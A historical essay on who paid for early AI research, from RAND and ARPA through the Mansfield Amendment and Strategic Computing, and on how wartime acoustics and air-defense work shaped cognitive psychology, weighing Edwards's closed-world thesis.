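Nobody could total up who paid for all of computing, but early AI is small enough to try. A handful of agencies and firms supported most of the work in its first thirty years, and much of it took place at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. The sums are fairly well known, but the reasons behind them are harder to recover. The fullest account of the money is *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a National Academies history of federal support for computing. It relies mainly on published work and interviews and makes little use of agency files, which are thin anyway. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), the historian William Aspray tells McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, that DARPA had 56 cartons of records for 25 years of operation, or about two a year.

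### Who paid before 1962

In 1955 and 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The Air Force paid for almost all of it through RAND, its think tank, and supplied the computer. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research also funded most of Simon and Newell's later work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s.

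John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project informally in 1957, by asking Jerome Wiesner, who ran the university's electronics laboratory, for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students, because his laboratory had agreed to support six mathematicians and had no work planned for them. A joint contract with the armed services funded the laboratory, but nobody in the Pentagon seems to have chosen the project.

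The 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name had a civilian sponsor. McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave them $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries. Companies paid their own employees. The foundation's officers had doubts, and one of them, Robert Morison, pressed the organizers to widen the list of participants. McCarthy remembered less interference from ARPA in the 1960s. The workshop still had some connection to military funding, because Newell and Simon came to present work that the Air Force had paid for.

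IBM might have become the field's main civilian patron. After Dartmouth it hired a physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a program that proved theorems in geometry, with McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy described a "purge" of AI at IBM in 1959. He blamed a philosopher who thought AI could never work, but he had also heard that IBM thought machines as smart as people were bad for its image when it wanted computers to look familiar to business customers. The National Academies confirm that an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, but the public relations motive is hearsay. If what McCarthy heard was right, the field lost a rich civilian sponsor to unease about thinking machines before ARPA had spent anything on AI. ARPA's programs cannot have caused that unease, though the wider Cold War may have contributed to it.

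### Licklider and command and control

In June 1961 the Pentagon gave the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972) the job of improving command and control, the people, procedures and machines through which commanders gather information and direct forces. According to Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, a study for the agency that November treated an automated system as the ultimate goal. But the study also warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and that a commander's staff would still have to do most of the information processing. The research it recommended included basic work on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which comes close to a definition of AI. The Pentagon therefore had its own reason to fund something like AI before Licklider, who usually gets the credit, arrived at the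 agency.

In October 1962, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on displays for air defense, took charge of what became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988) he recalled a budget of about $14 million, of which seven or nine million was already committed to the System Development Corporation (SDC), a RAND offshoot that owned a surplus SAGE computer. He hoped to spread the computer money over about ten laboratories.

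Licklider began his case for the program by criticizing batch processing, in which a user handed in a program and collected the results later. Most computers worked this way, but he thought it ridiculous for war, since nobody can direct a battle if he has to write the program in the middle of it. A commander needed a machine that responded while he was thinking. Such machines barely existed, but researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were eager to build them. Licklider argued that ARPA should fund their work and treat it as the foundation of command and control, and the agency's director agreed. Licklider then called his mission interactive computing at every opportunity, and he believed that the officials above him eventually did the same. The program also included AI, which he described in 1964 as a key to advanced command-and-control systems.

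Licklider did not share the priorities of the AI researchers he funded. Minsky and McCarthy saw interactive computing mainly as a convenient way to write AI programs. Licklider expected machines to take over human thinking eventually, but not for a considerable time, and he wanted to use the interval well. He was not predicting that machines would seize power, and he showed no alarm about their doing the thinking.

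Kita doubts that the military argument explains how Licklider spent the money. Eight of the first nine organizations he funded in 1963 had projects related to time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. The 1961 study had not mentioned it, and early time-sharing systems could not drive the graphic displays that a command post needs. Licklider defended time-sharing as economical, but he had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems such as SAGE. Kita concludes that he was pursuing his own earlier plan for a network of "thinking centers", where people would share libraries, programs and computing power over telephone lines.

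Kita traces this plan to a 1957 manuscript that Licklider called "The Truly SAGE System", a title that lends Edwards's argument some support. Licklider was directing military money toward a network for scholars, which weakens any claim that generals set the agenda. But his model of people at consoles linked to distant computers came from air defense.

### How free the researchers were

ARPA issued orders, and agents such as the Office of Naval Research turned them into contracts and made sure that progress reports came in. Licklider believed that he once got from concept to contract in two weeks. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962 and built its AI laboratory with ARPA money. He said that the agency "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He would submit a detailed proposal, and ARPA would give him less than he had asked for without telling him what to leave out.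 His favorite agent was an office that he supposed normally bought things like pencils, because it never asked him a question. ARPA itself occasionally complained that reports were overdue, and he sent them but saw no sign that anyone there read them.

Military funding for early AI was large by the standards of the 1950s. ARPA began funding MIT's Project MAC in 1963, and the project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

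McCarthy's freedom began only after ARPA had decided to fund him, however, and that decision was personal. He and Licklider had worked together at a Cambridge consulting firm. Licklider at first resisted his application because they had been too close, ignored his suggestion of an outside review, and eventually gave him a small contract. Licklider also set conditions when he cared about a topic, and these reflected his own interests rather than military requirements. He told MIT that he wanted time-sharing and interactive computing in its proposal, regarded AI as a necessary part of the project, and practically wrote some other laboratories' proposals himself. When Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) asked for a local computer to study how people and machines interact, Licklider made him work through a link to SDC's machine in Santa Monica. Engelbart called his first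 year very unproductive.

Military officials did pressure Licklider's office from above. In *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (1963), Licklider apologized to his researchers for postponing a meeting because his office, still called Command & Control Research, had just received an urgent task with "externally enforced" priority. One Pentagon official wanted him to connect a terminal to 24 databases, and another arranged for a letter questioning the value of his work. Licklider talked his way out of both. His shielding of the researchers may be why McCarthy never noticed much pressure.

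SRI's AI center, which opened in 1966, had the more openly military goal of developing automatons that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment. Its researchers built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its way around a few uncluttered rooms, and did lasting basic work on planning and machine vision.

### Forman, Kevles and the meaning of distortion

Historians of physics have had the same argument on a larger scale. In a 1987 article, "Behind Quantum Electronics", Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected American physics toward techniques and devices useful for national security, while physicists still believed they chose their own problems. He later studied Charles Townes's invention of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, at Columbia University. According to Zuoyue Wang's notice in Westwick's bibliography, Townes had the idea while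 contracting and consulting for the military, and Forman took this to show how much secret discussions mattered to scientific advances.

Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that money could distort physics only if physics had a natural course. He argued that it has none, because physics is whatever physicists do, and that military patronage had enlarged the field and supported a good deal of research with no obvious use in weapons.

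Forman and Kevles disagree less about what happened than about what military-funded physics should be compared with. Forman is surely right that a sponsor who pays for microwave research will get more of it, but Kevles is also right that nobody can observe the physics a disinterested sponsor would have funded with the same money. The useful questions about AI are narrower and easier to answer. They are whether the research looked different when someone else paid for it, and whether it changed when the military's rules changed.

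Scientists' testimony about military work has to be handled carefully. In the volume that Wang reviewed, David Edgerton finds that leading British scientists claimed either that pure science was peaceful or that it had contributed greatly to weapons, depending on the political mood. Grant proposals to the Pentagon probably overstated the military value of AI, and recollections twenty-five years later probably understate it. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, his review of a book of that title edited by Brian Bloomfield, McCarthy urged historians to read old proposals alongside the agencies' own memoranda, which show what the sponsor thought it was buying. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, applied part of this method to a later period by studying the Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. Such calls are good evidence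 of what a sponsor wants, but historians would need to examine the finished research to learn whether the sponsor got it.

### Microworlds

Edwards's boldest claim about the content of AI concerns microworlds, small artificial domains in which a program can know everything there is to know. Edwards links them to the war room, where planners also replaced an unruly world with a model whose rules they had set. The best-known example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user typed English sentences about colored blocks on a simulated table, and the program moved the blocks and explained what it had done. It performed impressively because its world contained nothing else and Winograd had fixed every property of the blocks. ARPA, the sponsor, knew about the method because Minsky and Seymour Papert described it in a 1970 proposal to the agency. They called such a model a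 fairyland, where almost every statement would be false if applied to the real world.

Limits of memory and method offer a simpler explanation for the small domains of early AI programs. Around 1960 the PDP-1, the computer on which McCarthy began at Stanford, normally came with 4,096 words of memory, about 9 kilobytes. Licklider remembered that when McCarthy headed a group planning MIT's future computing and called for a million bits, about fourteen times as much, those in charge thought the requirement preposterous. Computers had much more memory by 1970, but memory alone could not make searching for a plan manageable. A program that can choose among 10 actions at each step has ten billion possible ten-step plans, and one with 30 actions has about 590 trillion, so keeping the domain small was the obvious way to get a program to finish.

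Researchers with other sponsors also worked on small domains. At Bell Laboratories in 1950, Shannon wrote about programming a computer to play chess. IBM's geometry program followed a suggestion from Minsky, who liked geometry because a program could test its reasoning against a diagram. In *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, Skinner (2012) describes the "toy" problems that Newell and Simon worked on at Carnegie as an enormous achievement for their time.

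The best evidence against Edwards's link comes from speech recognition. In 1971 IPTO's director, Lawrence Roberts, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, told him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The scientists argued for a smaller domain when their military sponsor wanted something close to the open world. Edwards may still be right that microworlds and war rooms appealed to similar habits of mind. To show that those habits produced the method, he would need a case in which researchers could have handled a messier domain but the sponsor's outlook kept them from trying.

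### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

In November 1969, amid anger over Vietnam and the military's role in universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording the following year, but IPTO's managers still had to justify AI by its usefulness to the armed forces, so criticism of military science had helped tie the remaining research more closely to military uses.

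The amendment should have changed little if military needs had already been dictating the content of AI, and caused a shock if they had been irrelevant. Its effect was somewhere between and varied by laboratory. According to the National Academies, funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford did not fall much, but demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. McCarthy remembered officials asking what he would do for them in the next two years, and claiming to have abolished robotics because it was about production and they wanted "things that go bang". His laboratory kept working on robots, with some support for vehicles, though he could no longer say how anyone had justified that support. He thought ARPA's doctrines changed much more than the work it supported. SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robotics, suffered much more.

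Other accounts of the 1970s differ. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that ARPA cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily throughout the decade despite its failures. Both accounts can be true, because a field can grow while particular laboratories lose their contracts.

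The amendment was not the only cause. In 1969 Roberts had given AI its own line in IPTO's budget, which would have brought closer scrutiny in any case. Researchers had also promised too much. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and Moravec described colleagues who felt unable to promise less in each new proposal than in the last. The speech program cost $3 million a year for five years and ended in a quarrel over whether its best system had passed the test, because nobody had settled the details of testing at the start.

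Britain provides a comparison because the civilian Science Research Council paid for much of its AI research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of the field at the council's request, and funding for British AI then fell. His report also led the Pentagon to set up its own panel, after which ARPA moved money out of robotics. Britain had no Mansfield Amendment but cut funding at about the same time, which suggests that disappointing results would have brought cuts in America even without the amendment.

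British research was also fairly similar to American research. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh built Freddy, a robot that worked in a microworld, assembling wooden toys on a table. But the comparison is imperfect because British and American researchers read each other's papers and visited each other's laboratories.

Military money had a greater effect on the size of the field and on who could enter it. In his review of Bloomfield's book, McCarthy says that European AI long depended on the little funding left over from the established sciences, and that its laboratories were often led by older people who had made their reputations in other fields. ARPA had new money and hardly consulted the scientific establishment. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed approval from physicists and biologists on advisory committees.

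### Strategic Computing

DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. This time it named the military products in advance: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. DARPA meant these projects to spur general research on vision, speech, faster computers and expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. About 60 percent of the money was for industry. Of the 30 main contractors in software and AI, more than 20 were established defense firms.

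The National Academies give federal spending on AI for the first five years of Strategic Computing. The table shows the first and last years, in millions of dollars. The figures for Strategic Computing alone are the totals with it minus the totals without it.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73 |
| Applied research within Strategic Computing | 49 | 115 |
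| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 274 |
| Defense Department's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Defense Department's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

Strategic Computing put about $435 million into AI over the five years. The Defense Department supplied roughly 84 percent of all federal AI funding in both 1984 and 1988, so a change of funder cannot explain the shift toward applied work. Applied research rose from 58 to 69 percent of the total, and even outside the program its share rose from 22 to 46 percent. But funding for basic research also nearly doubled, with most of the increase coming from civilian agencies. The budget categories were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the research actually done.

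Contractors on the military projects had trouble meeting their milestones, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not fit it into larger systems. Firms that sold expensive computers for LISP, the main AI programming language, failed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with them. DARPA then shifted its high-performance computing work toward problems such as weather modeling.

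Speech recognition is the clearest case in these records of a sponsor influencing method. DARPA began funding speech research again in the mid-1980s, and this time it worked out the tests in advance with the researchers and held evaluations every year. Successful techniques spread quickly between groups, but the National Academies note that the common tests may also have narrowed the range of approaches. DARPA could have this effect by deciding what to measure, without telling any laboratory what to think. The methods that won were statistical. Carnegie researchers had tried them with ARPA money in the 1970s, and IBM had continued developing them after ARPA withdrew.

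Other governments funded similar research for civilian reasons. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned to spend $500 million over a decade on its Fifth Generation project, which covered AI software and new hardware. Among other things, the project aimed to make computers handle Japanese better. Garvey puts Britain's Alvey program at $500 million and the European Community's ESPRIT program at $1.5 billion over five years. The Japanese and American programs were similar partly because they drew on the same advice. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading promoter of expert systems, spoke at the Japanese project's launch in 1981, then returned home and warned Americans about it. Still, Japanese officials who wanted better office machines and American officials who wanted better weapons both paid for expert systems, so the choice of that technique depended more on what AI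 researchers were offering than on who was funding them.

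## Wartime laboratories, cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence

Edwards looks for the origins of early AI's picture of the mind in the laboratories of the Second World War. The contracts that document who paid for early AI don't show where these ideas came from. In three chapters of *The Closed World*, from "The machine in the middle" to "Constructing artificial intelligence", he follows a small group of researchers from war work into postwar psychology and computing. Their careers are easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether the war work also gave them their ideas, and the answer varies from person to person.

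### The slowest part of the weapon

A heavy anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, and a plane at 300 miles an hour covers about a mile and two-thirds in that time, so crews had to aim at the point where the plane would be. Mechanical predictors calculated that point, but a soldier still had to hold a sight on the target, and his jerks and delays went into the calculation along with the plane's real motion.

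In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis worked out why pilots who had just landed a B-17 bomber sometimes retracted the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The two controls looked alike and sat side by side, so he proposed giving them knobs that pilots could tell apart by touch. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones of the Air Force's medical laboratory analyzed 460 accounts of errors with cockpit controls, and in about half of them the pilot had operated the wrong control. Work of this kind became human factors research, which fits machines and tasks to the limits of human perception, attention and action.

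Radio operators had trouble hearing each other. Harvard Magazine's *Off the Record* describes crews in unpressurized planes who could not communicate by voice through their oxygen masks above 30,000 feet. The National Defense Research Committee's *Compasses, Odographs, Combat Acoustics, and Sonic Deception* (1946) lists the questions that followed, such as how much noise a person can stand and what clues the ear needs to understand a spoken message. Its foreword adds that the noise studies required psychologists as well as physicists and acousticians. The armed forces recruited psychologists to fix a communications problem, well before anyone proposed a new theory of mind.

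### Testing speech in noise

Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, under the psychologist S. S. Stevens, did much of this work in a boiler room below the university's Memorial Hall. Gizmodo reports that one contemporary called it "an inferno of sound" and that volunteers sat through seven-hour days of airplane noise for a month. Stevens found that the noise did surprisingly little harm to most skills, but it left people temporarily hard of hearing and made conversation very difficult, so the laboratory concentrated on speech.

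Its main tool was the articulation test, which GlobalSpec's *Architectural Acoustics* defines as a measure of the percentage of sentences, words or syllables that a listener correctly recognizes. Telephone engineers had devised such tests decades earlier. To compare two aircraft headsets, an experimenter put a talker in one room and several listeners in another, connected them through one of the headsets, and filled both rooms with noise at a fixed level. The talker read a list of words, placing each in the same short phrase to keep his voice even, and the listeners wrote down what they heard. The experimenter scored the sheets, changed the strength of the speech relative to the noise, and started a new list. Several rounds gave a curve of words recognized against signal-to-noise ratio. The same people then repeated the procedure with the other headset.

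The lists had to be equally hard, or differences in their difficulty would look like differences in the equipment. James Egan, who worked with Stevens, wrote twenty lists of 50 words and tried to give each the mix of speech sounds found in ordinary English. According to AudiologyOnline, he took the proportions from a 1923 count of 100,000 words in newsprint, and the match was only approximate.

Sampling error matters too. If a listener's true score is 50 percent, chance alone gives a single 50-word list a standard error of

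√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

When two headsets are each tried with one list, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 points. With all twenty lists, or 1,000 words, the standard error of each headset's score falls below 2 points. The laboratory needed so many volunteers and hours to reach that precision.

People could use the method without any view of how the mind works, and it soon spread beyond the armed forces. Egan (1948), in *Articulation testing methods*, presented it to ear and throat specialists, and audiologists adopted his word lists. Improbable Research's *Those peculiar Harvard Sentences, developed in a basement* (2016) notes that engineers still test cellphones and internet calls with sentences from the laboratory. The Navy also remained interested, and Webster (1972), in *Compendium of Speech Testing Material and Typical Noise Spectra*,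 gave its engineers lists and answer sheets for testing communications equipment.

### George Miller, from jamming to bits

George Miller joined the laboratory as a Harvard graduate student and studied the opposite problem, how to make enemy speech unintelligible. His 1946 dissertation, "The Optimal Design of Jamming Signals", was secret. A jammer has limited power, so he needs to know which noise hides the most speech. Intermittent noise works less well because listeners can piece together words from the fragments they hear during the gaps. In 1950 Miller and J. C. R. Licklider, who had also worked at the laboratory, published a study in which they switched speech on and off about ten times a second. Listeners understood most of the words even though half of the signal was missing.

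In 1951 Miller, George Heise and William Lichten reported a result that mattered more for theory. They measured how loud speech had to be, relative to the noise, for listeners to get half the items right. Spoken digits needed about −14 decibels, words in sentences about −4, and nonsense syllables about +3. The 17-decibel gap between digits and nonsense syllables means the syllables needed about fifty times as much power. A listener who knows that the next item must be a digit has only a few possibilities to choose from, whereas nonsense syllables can be almost anything. How well a word gets through therefore depends on which other words the listener thinks are possible, which a description of the radio and the ear leaves out.

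Claude Shannon published a way to measure information in 1948. In his theory, a message carries more information the more alternatives it rules out. A choice among *N* equally likely alternatives carries log₂ *N* bits, so a coin toss carries 1 bit and a choice among eight items carries 3.

Miller applied this measure to perception in a famous 1956 paper, "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". One of its main examples came from experiments by Irwin Pollack, who played tones one at a time and asked listeners to identify each by number. Listeners made no mistakes with sets of two or three tones, a few with four, and many with five or more. With fourteen tones, each tone carried 3.8 bits, but the listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits.

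Suppose that a listener hears eight equally likely tones, each worth 3 bits. She always names four of them correctly. The other four fall into two pairs, and she can tell which pair she is hearing but has to guess between its members. Half the time her answer leaves no doubt about the tone, and half the time it leaves a choice of two, which is 1 bit. The remaining doubt averages half a bit, so her answers carry

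3 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits.

Someone who identified six tones without error would convey about the same amount of information, since log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6. In this sense, people can tell apart about six tones. They can hear much finer differences between two tones played in succession, but they cannot reliably name more than about six.

Miller called the limit "channel capacity", the engineers' term for the most information a communication line can carry. It varied with the kind of judgment, with about five steps for loudness and four for saltiness. Miller acknowledged that musicians with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones, and joked that he was glad to have no time to discuss them. This is a large exception, since identifying one of 60 tones takes almost 6 bits.

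The second half of the paper showed that the engineers' measure, the bit, did not work for immediate memory. People can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they could not repeat even one word from a list of a thousand, which carries about 10. Yet they can repeat about five such words, or 50 bits. Miller concluded that memory holds a fixed number of "chunks", and that what counts as a chunk depends on what a person has learned. He suspected that both limits were close to seven only by coincidence.

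The paper is some of Edwards's best evidence. Miller wrote it with Navy money, through the laboratory where he had worked on jamming, and used a theory of telephone lines to describe people. Yet the comparison with a telephone line broke down at the chunk, the part of the paper that psychologists used most afterwards. The laboratory had also not turned Miller against behaviorism, the school that explained behavior by stimuli and rewards and avoided talk of inner processes. In his 1951 textbook, *Language and Communication*, he stated that the book's bias was behavioristic. By then he had spent most of a decade around the laboratory, so if its influence was decisive, it was slow.

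### Licklider and the person at the console

Licklider's best-known wartime finding concerned distortion. Vowels carry most of the power in speech, but consonants do much to distinguish one word from another. If a radio cuts off the peaks of the sound wave and then amplifies the rest, the voice sounds harsh but the consonants come through more strongly. In the 1950s Licklider moved to MIT, where he worked on how SAGE should present information to its operators.

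Licklider's 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis" began with a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did while he was supposedly thinking. About 85 percent of that time went on getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting data from different experiments on the same scale, and then saw the answer in seconds. He proposed that a person should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results while the computer did the routine work in between, quickly enough for the two to work through a problem together.

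Licklider contrasted this partnership with large automated systems in which people did the jobs that engineers had not managed to automate. He called such a system a "humanly extended machine", and SAGE was close to what he had in mind. So a psychologist who had worked on SAGE, the main technical example of the closed world, used it as a model of what to avoid. He kept its basic setup of an operator at a display connected to a fast computer. He also repeated an Air Force study group's guess that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980.

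### RAND's radar room and the Logic Theorist

Allen Newell left graduate study in mathematics for RAND in 1950 and soon joined three psychologists, John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman. They were building a copy of an Air Force radar station in Santa Monica to study how a whole crew works under pressure. Because real radar was impractical, Newell used a punched-card calculator to work out where imaginary aircraft would be at each moment, and printed a series of pictures like those on a radar scope. A crew tracked the blips, telephoned other positions and decided which planes looked hostile.

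The early crews were college students. They improved so much that the experimenters had to keep adding traffic, and they coped largely by learning which flights to ignore. The team attributed this to showing each crew its results and letting it reorganize its own work. This differs from the picture of operators who must react as predictably as circuits, although the Air Force liked the experiments enough to turn them into a training program for its air defense crews.

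Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who consulted for RAND, met Newell there in 1952. Both men were struck that a calculator had printed a map, because this meant that a computer could work with any symbols, not just numbers. In the autumn of 1954 Oliver Selfridge came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to give a talk on a program that he and Gerald Dinneen had written to recognize letters and simple shapes. The program cleaned up an image by comparing each spot with its neighbors, picked out the edges, and used features of the result to identify the shape. They ran it on a computer that Lincoln had built to test core memory for air defense. Newell later said that he began working on AI that afternoon.

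With Simon and Shaw he then designed the Logic Theorist. The program started from the statement to be proved and looked for a known one that it could turn into it. One of its simplest proofs takes two steps. The axiom

(A or A) implies A

holds for any statement A, so the program may put "not-p" in place of A:

(not-p or not-p) implies not-p.

By definition "not-p or not-p" means the same as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem:

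(p implies not-p) implies not-p.

When no substitution worked, the program looked for a theorem of the form "B implies C", where C was the goal, and tried to prove B. Trying every possible proof in order would eventually have succeeded but taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save time and sometimes fail. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Before the computer version was ready, Simon tested the design by giving cards to his family and some students and having each person act as one part of the program.

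Newell's calculator and Selfridge's talk connect this program directly to air defense, but its main idea, heuristics, has other sources. As an undergraduate, Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who taught rules of thumb for solving problems. Simon had argued since the 1940s that administrators look for a course of action that is good enough because they cannot compare them all. He traced this view of limited reason to his 1930s study of how Milwaukee ran its public recreation, and only later applied it to military problems.

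### A psychology fit for machines

Edwards generalizes from such cases in *We Defend Every Place*. He writes that fitting people into weapon systems required "a theory of human psychology commensurable with the theory of machines", meaning one that measures people and machines by the same standard.

Fitts supplied the plainest example in 1954, when he treated the movement of a hand to a target as a transmission of information. For a target of width *W* at distance *A*, he measured the difficulty as

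log₂(2*A* ÷ *W*) bits.

Touching a 1-inch target 8 inches away takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and halving the target's width raises this to 5. People managed roughly 10 bits a second, so the extra bit took them about a tenth of a second. A designer could now rate an operator's arm in bits per second, the same unit used for a cable.

Edwards is right that such a theory would have been useful, but it is doubtful that it was "required". Chapanis needed no theory of the mind to design his knobs, only the observation that people confuse similar levers. Behaviorists also had something to offer weapon designers. During the war B. F. Skinner, with money from the National Defense Research Committee, trained pigeons to steer a bomb by pecking at an image of its target. The military never used the pigeons, but the project shows that someone could fit a living creature into a weapon's controls while refusing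 to say anything about its inner processes.

Evidence in *We Defend Every Place* shows that the idea of describing a mind in a machine's terms is also older than these weapons. In his paper on computable numbers, written in 1935 and 1936, Alan Turing broke the work of a person calculating by hand into small steps, each fixed by the symbol in front of him and his state of mind, and then described a machine to do the same work. He was trying to settle a problem in mathematical logic. Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, goes back further, to the mid-nineteenth century, when Britain's automatic textile mills began to blur the line between the weaver's skill and the loom's. He attributes a narrower effect to Cold War money, which he says led AI researchers to present their work as a "science" of humanlike intelligence.

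### The same ideas elsewhere

Britain had a parallel tradition. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of the world and tries out actions on it. He compared this model to mechanical devices such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Craik also studied gun aiming, and found that people following a moving target correct themselves in separate steps about half a second apart. He died in a bicycle accident in 1945, as the war in Europe was ending.

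Donald Broadbent later worked at the research unit that Craik had directed. In one experiment he played three digits to a listener's left ear and, at the same time, three others to the right. If the left ear heard 7, 3, 6 and the right heard 9, 4, 2, people usually reported 736 and then 942, although the digits had arrived in pairs. Broadbent inferred that a filter lets one stream through while a brief memory holds the other. The problem mattered in practice to the air force, whose controllers often had to listen to several pilots at once. Broadbent (1958) opened *Perception and Communication* by remarking that psychologists' study of hearing lagged far behind their study of vision, even though they had plenty of data on the ear itself.

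Craik and Broadbent fit half of the closed-world thesis very well. They too worked on guns and cockpits and came to think of the mind as a device that processes signals. But Craik had done so by 1943, before the Cold War. British work therefore suggests that the machinery of the Second World War mattered more to the new psychology than American plans for managing the globe did.

Noam Chomsky is a harder case for Edwards. He worked in the MIT electronics laboratory that the armed services funded jointly, and *Syntactic Structures* (1957) thanks the Army, the Air Force and the Navy for support, along with the National Science Foundation and Eastman Kodak. But he argued against the engineers' model of language. Shannon had shown that a process that picks each word according to the few before it can produce fairly convincing English. Chomsky replied that an "if" requires a later "then", that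 a sentence between them can contain an "either" that requires its own "or", and that this nesting has no limit. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot keep track of an unlimited number of unfinished pairs. His approach to grammar grew out of his training in linguistics and logic at the University of Pennsylvania, and he had begun it before he arrived at MIT.

Other psychologists had never stopped studying thought. The Gestalt school, which began in Germany before the First World War, held that people perceive and reason in organized wholes. In the 1930s, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to think aloud about how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumor without destroying healthy tissue. Some saw that several weak rays could meet at the tumor. Newell and Simon later had people talk through logic problems in a similar way, to compare the transcripts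 with a program's steps. Since the 1920s, Jean Piaget had been charting in Geneva how children's reasoning develops. Jerome Bruner, who founded Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies with Miller in 1960, drew on Piaget and later complained that the cognitive movement had set out to study meaning but ended up studying information.

### The open mind

The historian Jamie Cohen-Cole agrees with Edwards that the Cold War shaped cognitive science, but he finds almost the opposite influence. In *The Open Mind* (2014) he argues that American intellectuals after 1945 prized people who were autonomous, creative and able to live with ambiguity. They thought democracy depended on such people, and they contrasted them with the rigid, obedient character they saw behind fascism and communism. In Cohen-Cole's account, cognitive psychologists presented the open mind as human nature, modeled it partly on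 themselves as people who form and revise hypotheses, and portrayed behaviorists as closed-minded.

His evidence comes from universities, foundations and schools more than from weapons projects. Bruner, for example, led a government-funded course for schoolchildren, "Man: A Course of Study", which taught about baboons and the Netsilik Inuit to ask what makes people human. It was meant to get ten-year-olds to reason like social scientists. In 1975, members of Congress attacked it for undermining American values.

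Edwards does allow for this kind of freedom. He writes that cyborgs, people who see their minds as information processors, found "flexibility, freedom, and even love" inside the closed world, which is a fair description of Licklider at his ideal console. But if the closed world explains both the operator who must behave like a circuit and the free spirit who questions everything, it does not predict which kind of psychology the Cold War should have produced. Cohen-Cole's account also has a gap, since there is nothing especially open-minded about naming tones or about the Logic Theorist. Edwards seems to be describing the field's experiments and equipment, and Cohen-Cole its ideals and its public case for itself.

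### What a shared laboratory proves

Shared people and places show that an idea could have passed from one project to another. To show that it did, a historian must identify a particular idea and find evidence that the person lacked it before the contact and had it afterwards. Newell's case comes close, because he dated his change of direction to Selfridge's talk and soon wrote a paper on programming a computer to play chess. Miller's study of digits and nonsense syllables is another example, because a problem from wartime radio led him to a question that Shannon's theory could answer. A contract alone proves little, since the same sponsors paid for Miller's work measuring information in bits and for Chomsky's attack on the model of language that went with it.

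Edwards's choice of people also matters, because he follows researchers who became important to cognitive science. Stevens ran the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory and had more contact with the military than most of his staff, but he spent the rest of his career measuring how the strength of a sensation grows with the strength of the stimulus, a nineteenth-century question. Hearing clinics used Egan's word lists. A fairer test would count how many of all the people on the laboratory's payroll came to think of the mind as an information processor, then do the same for psychologists who spent the war elsewhere.

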